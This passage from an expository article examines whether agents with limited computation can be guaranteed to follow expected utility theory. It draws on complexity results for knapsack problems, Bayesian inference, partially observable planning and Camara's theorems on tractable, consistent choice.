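# Can an agent with limited computation be guaranteed to follow a fixed decision theory?

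## What following a decision theory means, and what limited computation takes away

A decision theory is a rule for choosing among options, given the agent's beliefs and values. Under the best-known one, expected utility theory, the agent multiplies the value (the "utility") of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adds up the products, and chooses the option with the largest sum. The causal and evidential versions of the theory use different probabilities in the sum, which matters mainly when somebody predicts the agent's choice. Both versions usually assume that the agent can do this calculation, but people and computers have limited time and memory. Whether anyone can guarantee that such an agent follows one fixed decision theory, the same rule in every problem and at every time, depends a good deal on what "follows" means.

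A small packing problem from Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, shows the difficulty. A backpack holds a weight of 265, and the aim is to fill it with as much value as possible from ten items:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 31 | 141 | 46 | 30 | 74 | 105 | 119 | 160 | 59 | 71 |
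| Weight | 21 | 97 | 32 | 21 | 52 | 75 | 86 | 116 | 43 | 54 |

Each item is either in or out, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible packs, more than most people would check by hand. A natural shortcut is to add items in order of value per unit of weight, highest first, until the next one doesn't fit. This selects items 1 to 5, which are worth 322 in total. The best pack holds only items 2, 5 and 8, weighs exactly 265 and is worth 375.

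Nothing in this problem is uncertain. The agent knows every number and wants only a larger total, but if she packs 322, she has still failed to do what expected utility theory prescribes. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, a 2011 paper, extends the point to economics in general, where even rational agents with perfect information will often find it computationally intractable to act as the classical theory requires. The agent who packs 322 could defend her result in three ways, each of which relies on a different idea of what it is to follow the theory. She could say that she got 86% of the best total, that she might have found the rest with another hour, or that perhaps no better method was open to her in the time she had.

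### The axioms, and what they leave open

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard account of what the theory requires. It starts from preferences between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states its four axioms roughly as follows. Completeness means the agent can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means its preferences contain no cycles. Continuity means small changes in probability never abruptly reverse its preferences. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change the agent's preference between them.

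If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, then there is a utility function $u$ on outcomes such that the agent weakly prefers lottery $L$ to lottery $M$ exactly when

$$\sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \;\ge\; \sum_{\omega} M(\omega)\,u(\omega),$$

where $L(\omega)$ is the probability that $L$ gives to outcome $\omega$. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

Suppose an agent is indifferent between £40 for certain and a 60% chance of £100. If we assign a utility of 0 to getting nothing and 1 to getting £100, then £40 has a utility of 0.6. Now suppose the agent is offered either a 50% chance of £40 or a 35% chance of £100. Independence lets us replace the £40 with its equivalent, the 60% chance of £100, which turns the first option into a 30% chance of £100. The agent must therefore prefer the second option, which also has the higher expected utility (0.35 against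 0.3). Leonard Savage later extended the result to agents who start without any probabilities, deriving both a utility function and a set of probabilities from preferences that satisfy his axioms.

The theorem is about choices, not calculation. An observer can work out the utility function afterwards from what the agent chose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces this focus on choices to a shift in economics in the 1940s, from studying how people reason to studying what they choose. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out that the utilities and probabilities derived from such a theorem need not be the agent's actual desires and beliefs.

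An agent that can't calculate expected utilities may still maximise expected utility by following habits and rules of thumb. A textbook chapter, also called *Bounded Rationality*, illustrates this with an example from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. A fielder who moves so that the angle between her and the ball stays within a certain range will end up where the ball comes down, without computing its path.

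Bossaerts and colleagues call the general version of this a false defence, and they seem to be right about a theory that covers every problem. An agent whose choices always match the best pack has a method for solving the packing problem, whether that method is arithmetic, habit or instinct. If no feasible method exists, no feasible agent chooses "as if" it had one. In an example from the same textbook chapter, somebody offers you £100 to give the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. You are able to say "181 and 457", and saying it has the highest expected utility of anything you could do, but you almost certainly won't. The fielder's shortcut works because all flying balls are alike in the respect that matters, but a fixed decision theory also has to cover factoring and packing.

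### Why anyone wants coherence

Coherent preferences satisfy the axioms above, and coherent beliefs satisfy the laws of probability. The usual reason for wanting both is that an incoherent agent can accept a series of bets or trades that together guarantee it loses money.

Suppose a cyclist prefers a green bicycle to a red one, blue to green, and red to blue, and will pay £1 to swap her bicycle for one she prefers. She starts with the red one. A trader swaps it for the green one, then the green for the blue, then the blue for the red, collecting £1 each time. She now has her original bicycle and £3 less, and the trader can repeat the trades, which is why this is called a money pump.

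A Dutch book is a set of bets that exploits inconsistent beliefs in the same way. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain. He considers £6 a fair price for a ticket that pays £10 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays £10 if it doesn't. He buys both for £12, exactly one of them pays, and he loses £2 whether or not it rains. This inconsistency is easy to spot, but others are hard to find because two sentences can be equivalent in a way that only a very long proof reveals. An agent that never assigned different probabilities to such a pair would need something like logical omniscience, the knowledge of every logical consequence of its beliefs.

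Whether these arguments apply to an agent that nobody exploits is disputed. Both require someone who has noticed the agent's inconsistency, and an agent that considers each deal in isolation. Levine offers a reason that doesn't depend on one clever trader. Agents with exploitable preferences end up poorer, so competition may, over time, favour agents that look like maximisers of something. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) collects opposing arguments. Petersen (2023) constructed a rule for sequences of choices that protects an agent with incomplete preferences from every money pump. If that is right, the threat of exploitation does not support the completeness axiom, and a rational agent need not look like an expected utility maximiser. Bales (2023) argued that behaving like one can have large drawbacks and little benefit.

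Even transitivity has awkward cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by McNamara and colleagues on foraging animals, for whom the food on offer now is also a clue to what will turn up later. An animal that makes the most of such clues can choose in a cycle and still eat as well as possible. (One can reply that "berries, with more to come" and "berries, probably the last" are different options. The reply seems fair, but it makes coherence depend on how one describes the options.)

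For an agent with limited time, objections like Bales's look the most serious. An agent with cyclic preferences has good reason to drop a cycle once she knows about it. But that doesn't mean she should search all her preferences for cycles, because the computation may cost her more than any trader would take from her.

### Time, memory and hard problems

Computer scientists count time in elementary steps and memory in stored symbols, and measure how both grow with $n$, the length of the problem's description. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps stays below $k n^c$ for some constants $k$ and $c$. It is exponential if the number of steps is multiplied by some fixed factor each time $n$ increases by one, as $2^n$ is. At $n = 10$, an $n^2$ method takes 100 steps and a $2^n$ method takes 1,024. At $n = 100$, the first takes 10,000 steps and the second about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. A computer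 that checked a billion packs a second would take some 40 trillion years to check every pack that could be made from 100 items. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time.

Storing and checking beliefs leads to the same exponential growth. Unless its designers can simplify, a robot with opinions on just 50 logically independent propositions would need a separate probability for each of the $2^{50}$ combinations of true and false, which is over a quadrillion records. A full consistency test of 140 beliefs would have to go through about $1.4 \times 10^{42}$ combinations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, which takes this example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, puts the time at 20 billion years on a very fast supercomputer.

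P contains the yes-or-no questions that some method answers in polynomial time. "Does any item weigh more than 100?" is in P because one can answer it by reading down the list. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" comes with evidence that one can check in polynomial time. "Is there a pack worth at least 370?" is in NP because someone who is shown items 2, 5 and 8 can check them by adding up three values and three weights. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Finding the most valuable pack is NP-hard, and so is finding the largest group of Facebook users who are all friends with one another. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow uses a version of the Facebook example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on his blog, Computational Complexity. He says that for a group of 300, nobody knows a method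 significantly faster than trying all the groups.

Whether P and NP are the same class is an open question, so claims that a choice is intractable tend to carry the condition "unless P = NP". Fortnow is confident that the two classes differ but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. A computer can easily solve the ten-item problem, and much larger ones too if the weights are small whole numbers. It can use a table with a row for each item and a column for each possible weight (10 × 265 entries here), which becomes impractically large only when the weights are very long numbers. Fortnow grants that P and NP could differ while existing solvers work perfectly well on the problems people care about. But Bossaerts and colleagues report that many of the real-world instances researchers have studied turned out to be highly complex. Either way, NP-hardness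 casts doubt on a guarantee that covers every problem, but we can infer much less from it about how an agent will do on most of them.

Some arguments about hardness used to rest on a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time. 3-SAT is a standard problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$, and an internal model found the core of it without human input. So far, this changes little for an agent running on a real machine. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is plain exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory. The result also gives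 no faster algorithm for subset sum, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Subset sum is the special case of packing in which each item's value equals its weight, and the best methods for it still take roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps.

Some choices cannot be computed even with unlimited time. *Decisions over Sequences* (2022) finds that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can implement preference maximisation for choices over infinite sequences.

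Herbert Simon argued for building such limits into the theory long before anyone had defined NP. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* lists the "severe demands" of classical rationality: a definite payoff for every possible outcome, a complete ordering of the payoffs, and either certainty or definite probabilities about what each option leads to. Simon saw no evidence that people do these computations, or could do them, in any situation of real complexity. So he proposed to treat an organism's computing capacity as one of the constraints on its choice, like its top running speed. In chess, for example, sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight a side, allow about $10^{24}$ legal variations. In the two positions Simon tried, a player who looked only for clearly won positions, and stopped on finding a sure way to one, needed to examine fewer than 100. (Stopping at what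 is good enough later became known as satisficing, and the general approach as bounded rationality.) Two positions and a rough estimate are weak evidence, but the argument hardly depends on the exact figure. More importantly, Simon conceded that the shortcuts organisms actually use may not be the best ones available to them. An agent that is allowed to simplify therefore needs some other standard to tell good simplifications from bad ones.

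### Five guarantees

There are at least five such standards, and even in the packing problem, meeting one does not ensure meeting the others. An agent has to infer, choose, keep its beliefs consistent, decide how long to think, describe the world and sometimes reason about itself. For each of these tasks, we ask which of the five standards an agent with limited computation can still be guaranteed to meet.

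*Exact compliance* means that in every problem, the agent picks what the theory prescribes for its true utility function. In the packing example, the agent must pick the 375 pack, and it must also pick the best pack for every other list of items. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time agent can comply exactly, even on packing problems alone.

*As-if compliance* requires only that the agent's choices fit the maximisation of some utility function, perhaps not its true one. This requirement can be very easy to meet. Several writers cited in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* have observed that even an "agent" that does nothing counts as a utility maximiser. Similarly, somebody who always leaves the backpack empty is coherent if we assume she prefers it empty.

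*Near-optimality* means that the agent always gets at least a stated fraction of the best achievable value, or falls short of it by at most a stated amount. The value-per-weight shortcut reached 86% of the best value above, but on its own it guarantees nothing. If one item has value 2 and weight 1, and another has value 265 and weight 265, the shortcut packs the first and has no room for the second. An agent can fix this by comparing the shortcut's pack with the single most valuable item and taking whichever is worth more. As long as every item fits on its own, this always yields at least half of the best total, because the shortcut's pack and the first item that didn't fit are together worth at least as much as the best pack. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, shows that for many goals, given standard conjectures about hardness, an agent with limited time cannot combine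 a guarantee of this kind with as-if compliance.

*Compliance in the limit* means that the agent's failures vanish, or vanish on average, as it keeps computing and learning. An agent that goes through the 1,024 packs one by one and keeps the best so far will end up with the 375 pack. The same guarantee holds for 100 items, but the search would take 40 trillion years. For beliefs, the leading example is logical induction, which prices mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. Its defining condition, as Levine gives it, is that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit against the prices.

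*Bounded optimality* means that the agent runs the best program its machine can run in its environment. With ten seconds and a slow processor, that program might well be the shortcut that packs 322, in which case the agent would be bounded optimal but fail at exact compliance. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) develops a similar idea, in which the decision maker chooses among Turing machines and her utility depends on both the payoff and the complexity of the computation. To choose well, she needs beliefs about how long each machine will run and how good its output will be. Those beliefs can be false, and finding the best program may be harder than packing the bag.

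## The cost of exact inference and planning

The agent with the backpack knew every number in her problem. Most choices also involve uncertainty, so she has to work out probabilities before she can compare her options. This step, which computer scientists call inference, can be as hard as packing the backpack, even when there are only two options.

### Storing many beliefs in a small network

The usual way to spare the robot with 50 opinions its $2^{50}$ separate probabilities is a Bayesian network. This is a graph with a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the second depends directly on the first. The arrows never form a loop. The variables with arrows into $X$ are the parents of $X$, and each variable has a table with the probability of its values for every combination of its parents' values. To get the probability of a complete description of the world,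 one multiplies an entry from each table:

$$\Pr[X_1,\dots,X_n] = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr[X_i \mid \pi_i],$$

where $\pi_i$ stands for the parents of $X_i$. If none of the robot's 50 variables has more than three parents, each table needs at most $2^3 = 8$ numbers, and the whole network at most 400.

That solves the storage problem, but the robot also has to answer questions such as "given what I have observed, how probable is rain?" The direct method adds up the products for every combination that fits the observations. With ten of the 50 variables observed, there are still $2^{40}$ combinations, or about a trillion. Cleverer methods exist, but in 1990 the computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference is NP-hard. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that this is because a network can encode a logical formula.

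### A formula inside a network

To encode the formula "($x$ or $y$) and (not $x$ or $z$) and (not $y$ or not $z$)", let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be independent fair coins, with heads for true. Each bracket gets a node whose parents are the variables in the bracket, with a table that makes the node true with probability 1 if the bracket holds and 0 otherwise. A chain of "and" nodes then links the bracket nodes. Each "and" node is true exactly when both its parents are, and the last one is $A$.

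Two of the eight possible assignments make the whole formula true: $x$ and $z$ true with $y$ false, or $y$ true with the other two false. So $A$ has a probability of 2/8. For a formula with $n$ variables,

$$\Pr[A = \text{true}] = \frac{\text{number of satisfying assignments}}{2^n}.$$

The probability of $A$ is above zero exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast way to tell whether $A$ is possible would therefore be a fast way to solve 3-SAT, and with it every problem in NP. The network stays small, since no node needs more than three parents. But if a formula with 100 variables has a single solution, the agent has to distinguish a probability of $2^{-100}$ from zero.

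Exact inference requires counting a formula's solutions, because the probability depends on how many there are. Counting them can be hard even when finding one is trivial. For example, setting every variable to true satisfies any formula that contains no "not". Yet Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, proved that counting the solutions of such formulas is intractable, even when the brackets are short and each variable appears only a few times. For most of the restricted kinds of formula in the paper, estimating the count is intractable too. An agent can therefore be sure that an outcome is possible and still have no feasible way to find its probability, which it needs to calculate expected utility.

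### Settling for an estimate

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that guaranteeing even an approximate probability is NP-hard, whether the bound is on absolute or relative error. If the true probability is $p$, an estimate $V$ has an absolute error of at most $\epsilon$ when $p - \epsilon \le V \le p + \epsilon$, and a relative error of at most $\epsilon$ when $p/(1+\epsilon) \le V \le p(1+\epsilon)$.

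For relative error, this follows almost immediately. $V$ must be zero when $p$ is zero and positive otherwise, so even a very loose estimate is enough to tell whether the formula has a solution.

An agent can keep her absolute error to at most 0.5 without looking at the network, by always answering 0.5, but she can't guarantee a smaller error with little computation. Suppose a program could estimate any conditional probability to within 0.4. We tell it that $A$ is true and ask for the probability of $x$. The right answer is 0.5, so the program may return anything from 0.1 to 0.9, say 0.3. An estimate below 0.5 means that the true probability is below 0.9, so at least one solution has $x$ false. We fix $x$ as false and ask about $y$. The right answer is now 1, so the estimate is at least 0.6, which means $y$ can be true. We fix that as well and ask about $z$, for which the right answer is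 0 and the estimate is at most 0.4, so $z$ can be false. These three rough estimates have solved the formula, and $n$ of them would solve a formula with $n$ variables. If the formula has no solution, the resulting assignment will fail a quick check. The same method works for any error below 0.5.

Letting a program make random choices and occasionally fail doesn't help, unless such programs can efficiently solve every problem in NP, which complexity theorists don't expect.

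The hardness result holds for networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0, according to *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997). The paper gives a fast randomised method for networks without such extremes. Huggins describes the condition using a ratio for each value of each variable, which is the largest probability of that value in the variable's table divided by the smallest. If an alarm sounds with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, depending on its parents, the ratio for sounding is 3. The method gives a good relative estimate in polynomial time as long as no ratio exceeds some polynomial in the network's size, at least when the agent has only a few observations. The bracket nodes above fail the condition because their probabilities jump from 0 to 1.

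Huggins concludes that determinism is the main obstacle to efficient inference. This is a problem for a general theory of choice, because people's models of the world contain many exact rules. For example, a contract either pays out or doesn't, and a column of figures has one correct total.

### From probabilities to choices

The agent may not need the probability, since she only has to pick the better option. Liu (2026) studied this case in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*. The states of the world, the options and the utilities are few and fixed. The agent receives a signal and has a full description of the process that produced it, given as a circuit with some random inputs, but she doesn't have a list of how probable each signal is in each state.

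Suppose a regulator has to approve or reject a drug, with these utilities:

| | Drug is safe | Drug is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 10 | 1 |
| Reject | 4 | 5 |

The regulator should approve the drug if it is more than 40% likely to be safe. She knows how the trial and the laboratory work, and she has the test report. Liu proved that no polynomial-time procedure picks the better option for every possible test and report, unless P equals a class called PP, which would imply P = NP. This holds for every decision problem except those in which one option is best in every state. The proof constructs a test whose report puts the probability just above or just below 40%, depending on whether more than half of the assignments to some formula satisfy it. The test needs only two possible reports. In Camara's theorems, by contrast, the difficulty comes from an enormous menu of options.

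Near-optimal decisions are also hard to guarantee after every report. By always rejecting, the regulator gets at least 40% of the best expected utility, because she gets 4 out of 10 if the drug is safe and 5 out of 5 if it isn't. Always approving guarantees only 20%. Liu shows that guaranteeing even slightly more than 40% is intractable unless P = NP. So the best tractable guarantee, like the estimate of 0.5, doesn't require reading the report.

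A guarantee about the regulator's average result is easier to get. If safe and unsafe drugs are equally common, approving every drug yields 5.5 on average, and a regulator who always knew the truth would get 7.5, so approving everything already achieves 73% of the best average. Guaranteeing more than that for every possible test is also intractable, but the proof needs a stronger assumption, BPP ≠ SZK, on which some cryptography also relies, and tests whose reports can take exponentially many forms. If the number of forms is modest, the regulator can simulate the test many times and, with high probability, get close to the best average. This seems to be the most useful positive result for an agent who faces many similar decisions and can tolerate an occasional bad one.

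### Planning ahead

So far the agent has made one choice. The standard model for a series of choices is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state and the agent picks an action. The state and the action determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation.

Suppose a doctor treats a patient for 20 days, and the disease has five stages. If she can see the stage, her policy is a table with 5 × 20 = 100 entries, and she can fill it in by working backwards from the last day. This takes polynomial time in the number of states. (Five stages is a very short list, however. If the state consists of 50 yes-or-no facts, there are $2^{50}$ states, and a method that has to go through them all is no help.)

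Now suppose she sees only a daily test, which comes out positive or negative. The best treatment may depend on the whole record of results, and 20 results can form over a million records. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning with partial observation is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and a PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any of them. The class includes all of NP. If the doctor gets no test results, the problem is NP-complete, since she needs only a fixed list of treatments.

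Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis found that a designer probably can't avoid the problem by computing a policy once, before the agent runs. Even after unlimited advance computation, the agent most likely couldn't carry out an optimal policy with polynomial time and memory while it is running. This may be the most discouraging of these results for anyone who wants to guarantee a machine's behaviour.

Near-optimal policies are also hard to guarantee. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that for some versions of the problem, no polynomial-time method guarantees a policy within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the best. For others, such a method would imply that some complexity classes, such as P and NP, are equal.

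Without a last day, the problem becomes undecidable. No program, however long it runs, can always tell whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability, or whether some policy earns more than a given total reward. Discounting later rewards doesn't change this, but it does make estimates possible. If each day counts for 90% as much as the day before, everything after day 100 makes up less than 0.003% of the largest possible total, so the doctor can ignore it and plan for 100 days. But planning for 100 days is again a PSPACE-complete problem, with a much longer list of possible records.

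When several agents plan jointly, each with its own observations, their planning problem is complete for a still larger class, NEXP. P and NEXP have been proved to differ, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve this problem in general, and that conclusion doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

### Restricting the inputs

In cognitive science, many researchers model perception and reasoning as Bayesian inference. When critics object that this inference is intractable, a common reply is that the brain only approximates it. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that approximation alone doesn't make a calculation tractable. Their example is finding the most probable explanation, such as the combination of diseases that best accounts for a patient's symptoms. This is NP-hard, and so is finding a combination that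 is nearly as probable. It is even NP-hard to find one whose probability is at least $q$, for any $q$ between 0 and 1.

Restricting the problems the agent has to solve does help. The most important restriction limits a network's treewidth, which measures how far the network is from being a tree. To find the treewidth, we first link any two variables that have a child in common and ignore the direction of the arrows. We then arrange the variables in overlapping groups that form a tree, so that every linked pair shares a group and the groups containing any given variable are connected. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that makes the largest group as small as possible.

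The standard exact method keeps a table for each group, so its running time is exponential in the treewidth but linear in the size of the network. In a chain of 1,000 yes-or-no variables, each depending only on the one before, every group has two variables, so every table has four entries. At a treewidth of 40, a single table has $2^{41}$ entries, about 2.2 trillion. An agent whose problems all have low treewidth can therefore follow the decision theory exactly. Kwisthout and colleagues stress that this restriction reduces the range of problems she can handle without making her answers less accurate.

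Other restrictions make inference tractable in particular fields. For example, inferring a person's goals from her actions is hard in general if she may be pursuing many goals at once, but it becomes tractable if the most probable combination of goals has a high probability.

Many people who build inference programs will say that hard cases are rare and that their programs run fast. Kwisthout and colleagues don't dispute that experience. They explain that the programs do well on the inputs for which the problem is tractable, while the model they are meant to implement covers all inputs. Liu also accepts that particular tests may be easy to interpret, and leaves open how often the hard ones come up in practice.

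The objection that hard cases are rare works well against anyone who infers that Bayesian agents can't exist, but it is a much weaker defence of a guarantee. A designer who relies on it needs evidence about how often the agent's surroundings produce problems of each kind. By contrast, she can check before switching the agent on that every network it uses has a treewidth below 20. Someone other than the designer may also choose the agent's problems. Liu suggests that a sender of information could deliberately make the decisive part hard to extract, as a company might do in its accounts. If so, hard cases would be most common where the agent has an opponent.

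### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

Until October 2026, there was an argument that low treewidth is the only way to make inference fast that depends on the network's shape alone. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag made it in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010). They started from a theorem by Dániel Marx about constraint problems, which ask for values that satisfy a list of rules about pairs of variables. They turned each constraint problem into a network, much as above, with a node for every rule. The difficult part was keeping the treewidth from rising by more than a constant. A single "and" node with all the rules as parents would have raised it enormously, so they threaded a chain of small "and" nodes through the groups. They concluded that no polynomial-time method handles networks of unbounded treewidth, unless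 the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Kwisthout (2015) extended the argument to finding the most probable values for a chosen set of variables.

The exact hypothesis is that there is some constant $c$ greater than 1 such that any method for 3-SAT needs at least on the order of $c^n$ steps for the hardest formulas with $n$ variables. Checking every assignment takes $2^n$ steps. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, mentions a method from 1985 that takes about $1.618^n$. For 100 variables, this cuts the number of steps from roughly $10^{30}$ to $10^{21}$, but the growth is still exponential, as it was with every other improvement for decades.

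The refutations by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models showed that no such constant exists. A simplified proof by Shiva Kintali, which Cook quotes, shows that for every $\epsilon$ above zero there is a method that takes $2^{\epsilon n}$ steps multiplied by a polynomial that depends on $\epsilon$. In a 2026 post in his blog's *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$. This grows more slowly than any exponential but faster than any polynomial, so P could still differ from NP. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag had pointed out in 2010 that an algorithm of this kind would refute the hypothesis without settling P versus NP.

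Anthropic's algorithm, like OpenAI's, also counts the satisfying assignments. Dividing this count by $2^n$ gives the probability of the node $A$, so exact inference no longer needs exponential time for networks that encode a 3-SAT formula in this way.

Among the results above, only the treewidth argument and its extension depended on the hypothesis:

| What no polynomial-time method can do in every case | What the proof assumes |
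|---|---|
| Exact inference, or estimates with a guaranteed error | P ≠ NP |
| Near-best choice after every signal | P ≠ NP |
| Near-best choice on average, with exponentially many signals | BPP ≠ SZK |
| Finite planning with partial observation | P ≠ PSPACE, which follows from P ≠ NP |
| Joint planning with separate observations | Nothing unproved |
| Inference on any family of network shapes with unbounded treewidth | The Exponential Time Hypothesis |

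The claim in the last row may still be true, but it no longer has a proof. Low treewidth is still sufficient for fast inference, because the method that exploits it still works, and if P ≠ NP, no method is fast on all networks. But it is again possible that some other family of shapes, with no limit on its treewidth, also allows fast inference. The assumption BPP ≠ SZK is unaffected, although what happened to the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a reason to trust results that need only P ≠ NP somewhat more than results that need a stronger assumption.

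Szeider's thresholds show that OpenAI's algorithm is far from helping an agent with a deadline. The version in the main text beats exhaustive search only on formulas with at least $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. A version in an appendix does better, but it is still an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number far larger than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. These figures apply only to OpenAI's algorithm, and somebody may well find a more practical one.

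## Why an agent may have to choose between consistency and good results

An agent who has been given every probability, and whose decisions each have only two options, can still run into trouble if she has many decisions to make at once. An investor who has to take or leave each of 100 assets has $2^{100}$ possible portfolios, and if she cares about the portfolio as a whole, she can't judge one asset without thinking about the others. Camara found that as-if compliance and near-optimality can conflict in this situation.

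### Many decisions, chosen freely

In Camara's model, an outcome is a list of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, one for each decision. The numbers could be the income from each asset, or the amount of each product in a shopping basket. The agent chooses between lotteries over such lists. The argument relies mostly on "product menus", in which each decision has its own short list of options and no weight limit or budget rules out any combination. The agent therefore only has to consider whether a combination is good. The backpack is not a product menu, because packing one item can leave no room for another.

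The difficulty arises because the options can depend on the same chance events. For example, two assets might both pay out if the price of oil rises, or one might pay out if it rises and the other if it falls. If every payoff were certain and the agent always preferred more to less, she could take the highest payoff in each decision.

Camara models an agent's choice as the output of a Turing machine that reads a description of the menu. The description lists each decision's options separately, so 100 decisions with two options each take 200 entries, even though they allow $2^{100}$ combinations. The agent is tractable if she chooses in time polynomial in the description's length. Camara calls her "rational" if her choices maximise the expected value of the same continuous utility function in every menu. This standard is as-if compliance. The menus include every product menu and every choice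 between two lotteries, and the two-way choices determine the function apart from its zero and unit.

These conditions apply to how the agent chooses across all menus. They don't rule out any choice from a single menu, because a program can store the right answer for that menu and print it when the menu comes up. A program can do the same for any finite set of menus.

### Deciding each matter in isolation

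An agent has two assets, each of which pays £1 on one side of the same fair coin toss. She can have both pay on heads, or hedge by having one pay on heads and the other on tails. Each asset pays half the time under either arrangement. If her utility is the square root of her total income, she prefers the hedged pair, which gives her a utility of 1 for certain, while the unhedged pair gives her $\sqrt{2}$ half the time, or about 0.71 on average. If her utility is the square of her income, she prefers the unhedged pair, which gives her an average utility of 2 rather than 1.

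An agent is indifferent to hedging if her utility is additively separable, which means that it is a sum with one term for each decision:

$$u(x) = u_1(x_1) + u_2(x_2) + \dots + u_n(x_n).$$

She can then choose each asset without looking at the rest. Economists call this narrow choice bracketing, and experimenters have often observed it in people.

Camara's first theorem concerns agents with symmetric preferences, who don't care which decision a payoff comes from. This is plausible for income, since a pound from one asset is as good as a pound from another, but not for groceries. The theorem is that if P ≠ NP, and such an agent is tractable and maximises the expected value of some utility function, then that function is additively separable. She therefore behaves as if she made each decision in isolation. Conversely, if her utility function is additively separable and easy to compute, she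 can maximise its expected value on every product menu by solving $n$ small problems, one for each decision.

The condition is very restrictive. Suppose the agent cares only about her total income, so her utility is $f(x_1 + x_2 + \dots)$. This is additively separable only if $f$ is a straight line, which makes her indifferent to risk. Economists usually consider risk neutrality a strong assumption, but here it follows from requiring her to be consistent and reasonably fast. Unless P = NP, a reasonably fast investor who dislikes risk will fail to maximise her expected utility in some menus.

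### Turning a formula into a menu

The proof uses a problem called MAX 2-SAT. Its input is a formula made of brackets, each containing two variables or their negations, and the task is to make as many brackets true as possible. Michael Garey and colleagues proved in 1976 that the problem is NP-hard. Camara shows how to turn any such formula into a product menu, so that the agent's best choice gives the answer.

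The simplest case is an agent whose utility is her largest single payoff, like someone who can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. Take the brackets "$x$ or $y$", "not $x$ or $y$" and "not $x$ or not $y$". We set up three equally likely events, one for each bracket, and turn each variable into a decision between two tickets:

| Ticket | Event 1: $x$ or $y$ | Event 2: not $x$ or $y$ | Event 3: not $x$ or not $y$ |
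|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ true | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $x$ false | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $y$ true | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $y$ false | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A ticket wins in an event if it makes that event's bracket true. The agent needs only one winning ticket, so she gets a utility of 1 if either of her two choices makes the bracket true, and 0 otherwise. Her expected utility is therefore the proportion of brackets that her choices make true. Here she should choose "$x$ false" and "$y$ true", which makes all three true. The same mechanical conversion works for a formula with thousands of brackets, so an agent who always chose the best tickets quickly would give us a fast method for MAX 2-SAT and hence for every problem in NP.

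The tickets need adjusting for other utility functions. If the agent's utility is the square of her total income, the tickets above would give her 4 when both halves of a bracket are true and only 1 when one half is, so she would favor brackets with both halves true. Camara splits each event into three equal parts, one for each way a bracket can be true (both halves, only the first, or only the second). A ticket pays in a given part if its variable has the value required for that case. The payment is $\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.82, in the part for "both halves" and 1 in the others. The agent's average utility over the three parts is then 14/9 if the bracket is true in any of these ways and 6/9 if it is false, so her expected utility again depends only on how many brackets are true.

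The full proof covers every symmetric utility function that is not additively separable. Any such function makes the agent care about hedging for at least some payoffs. If she prefers payoffs that come together, the reduction starts from MAX 2-SAT. If she prefers to spread them, it starts from the opposite problem of making as few brackets true as possible, which is also NP-hard.

### The cost of consistency

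An agent who decides each matter in isolation stays consistent and saves a lot of time. But she can do very badly if her true utility is not separable.

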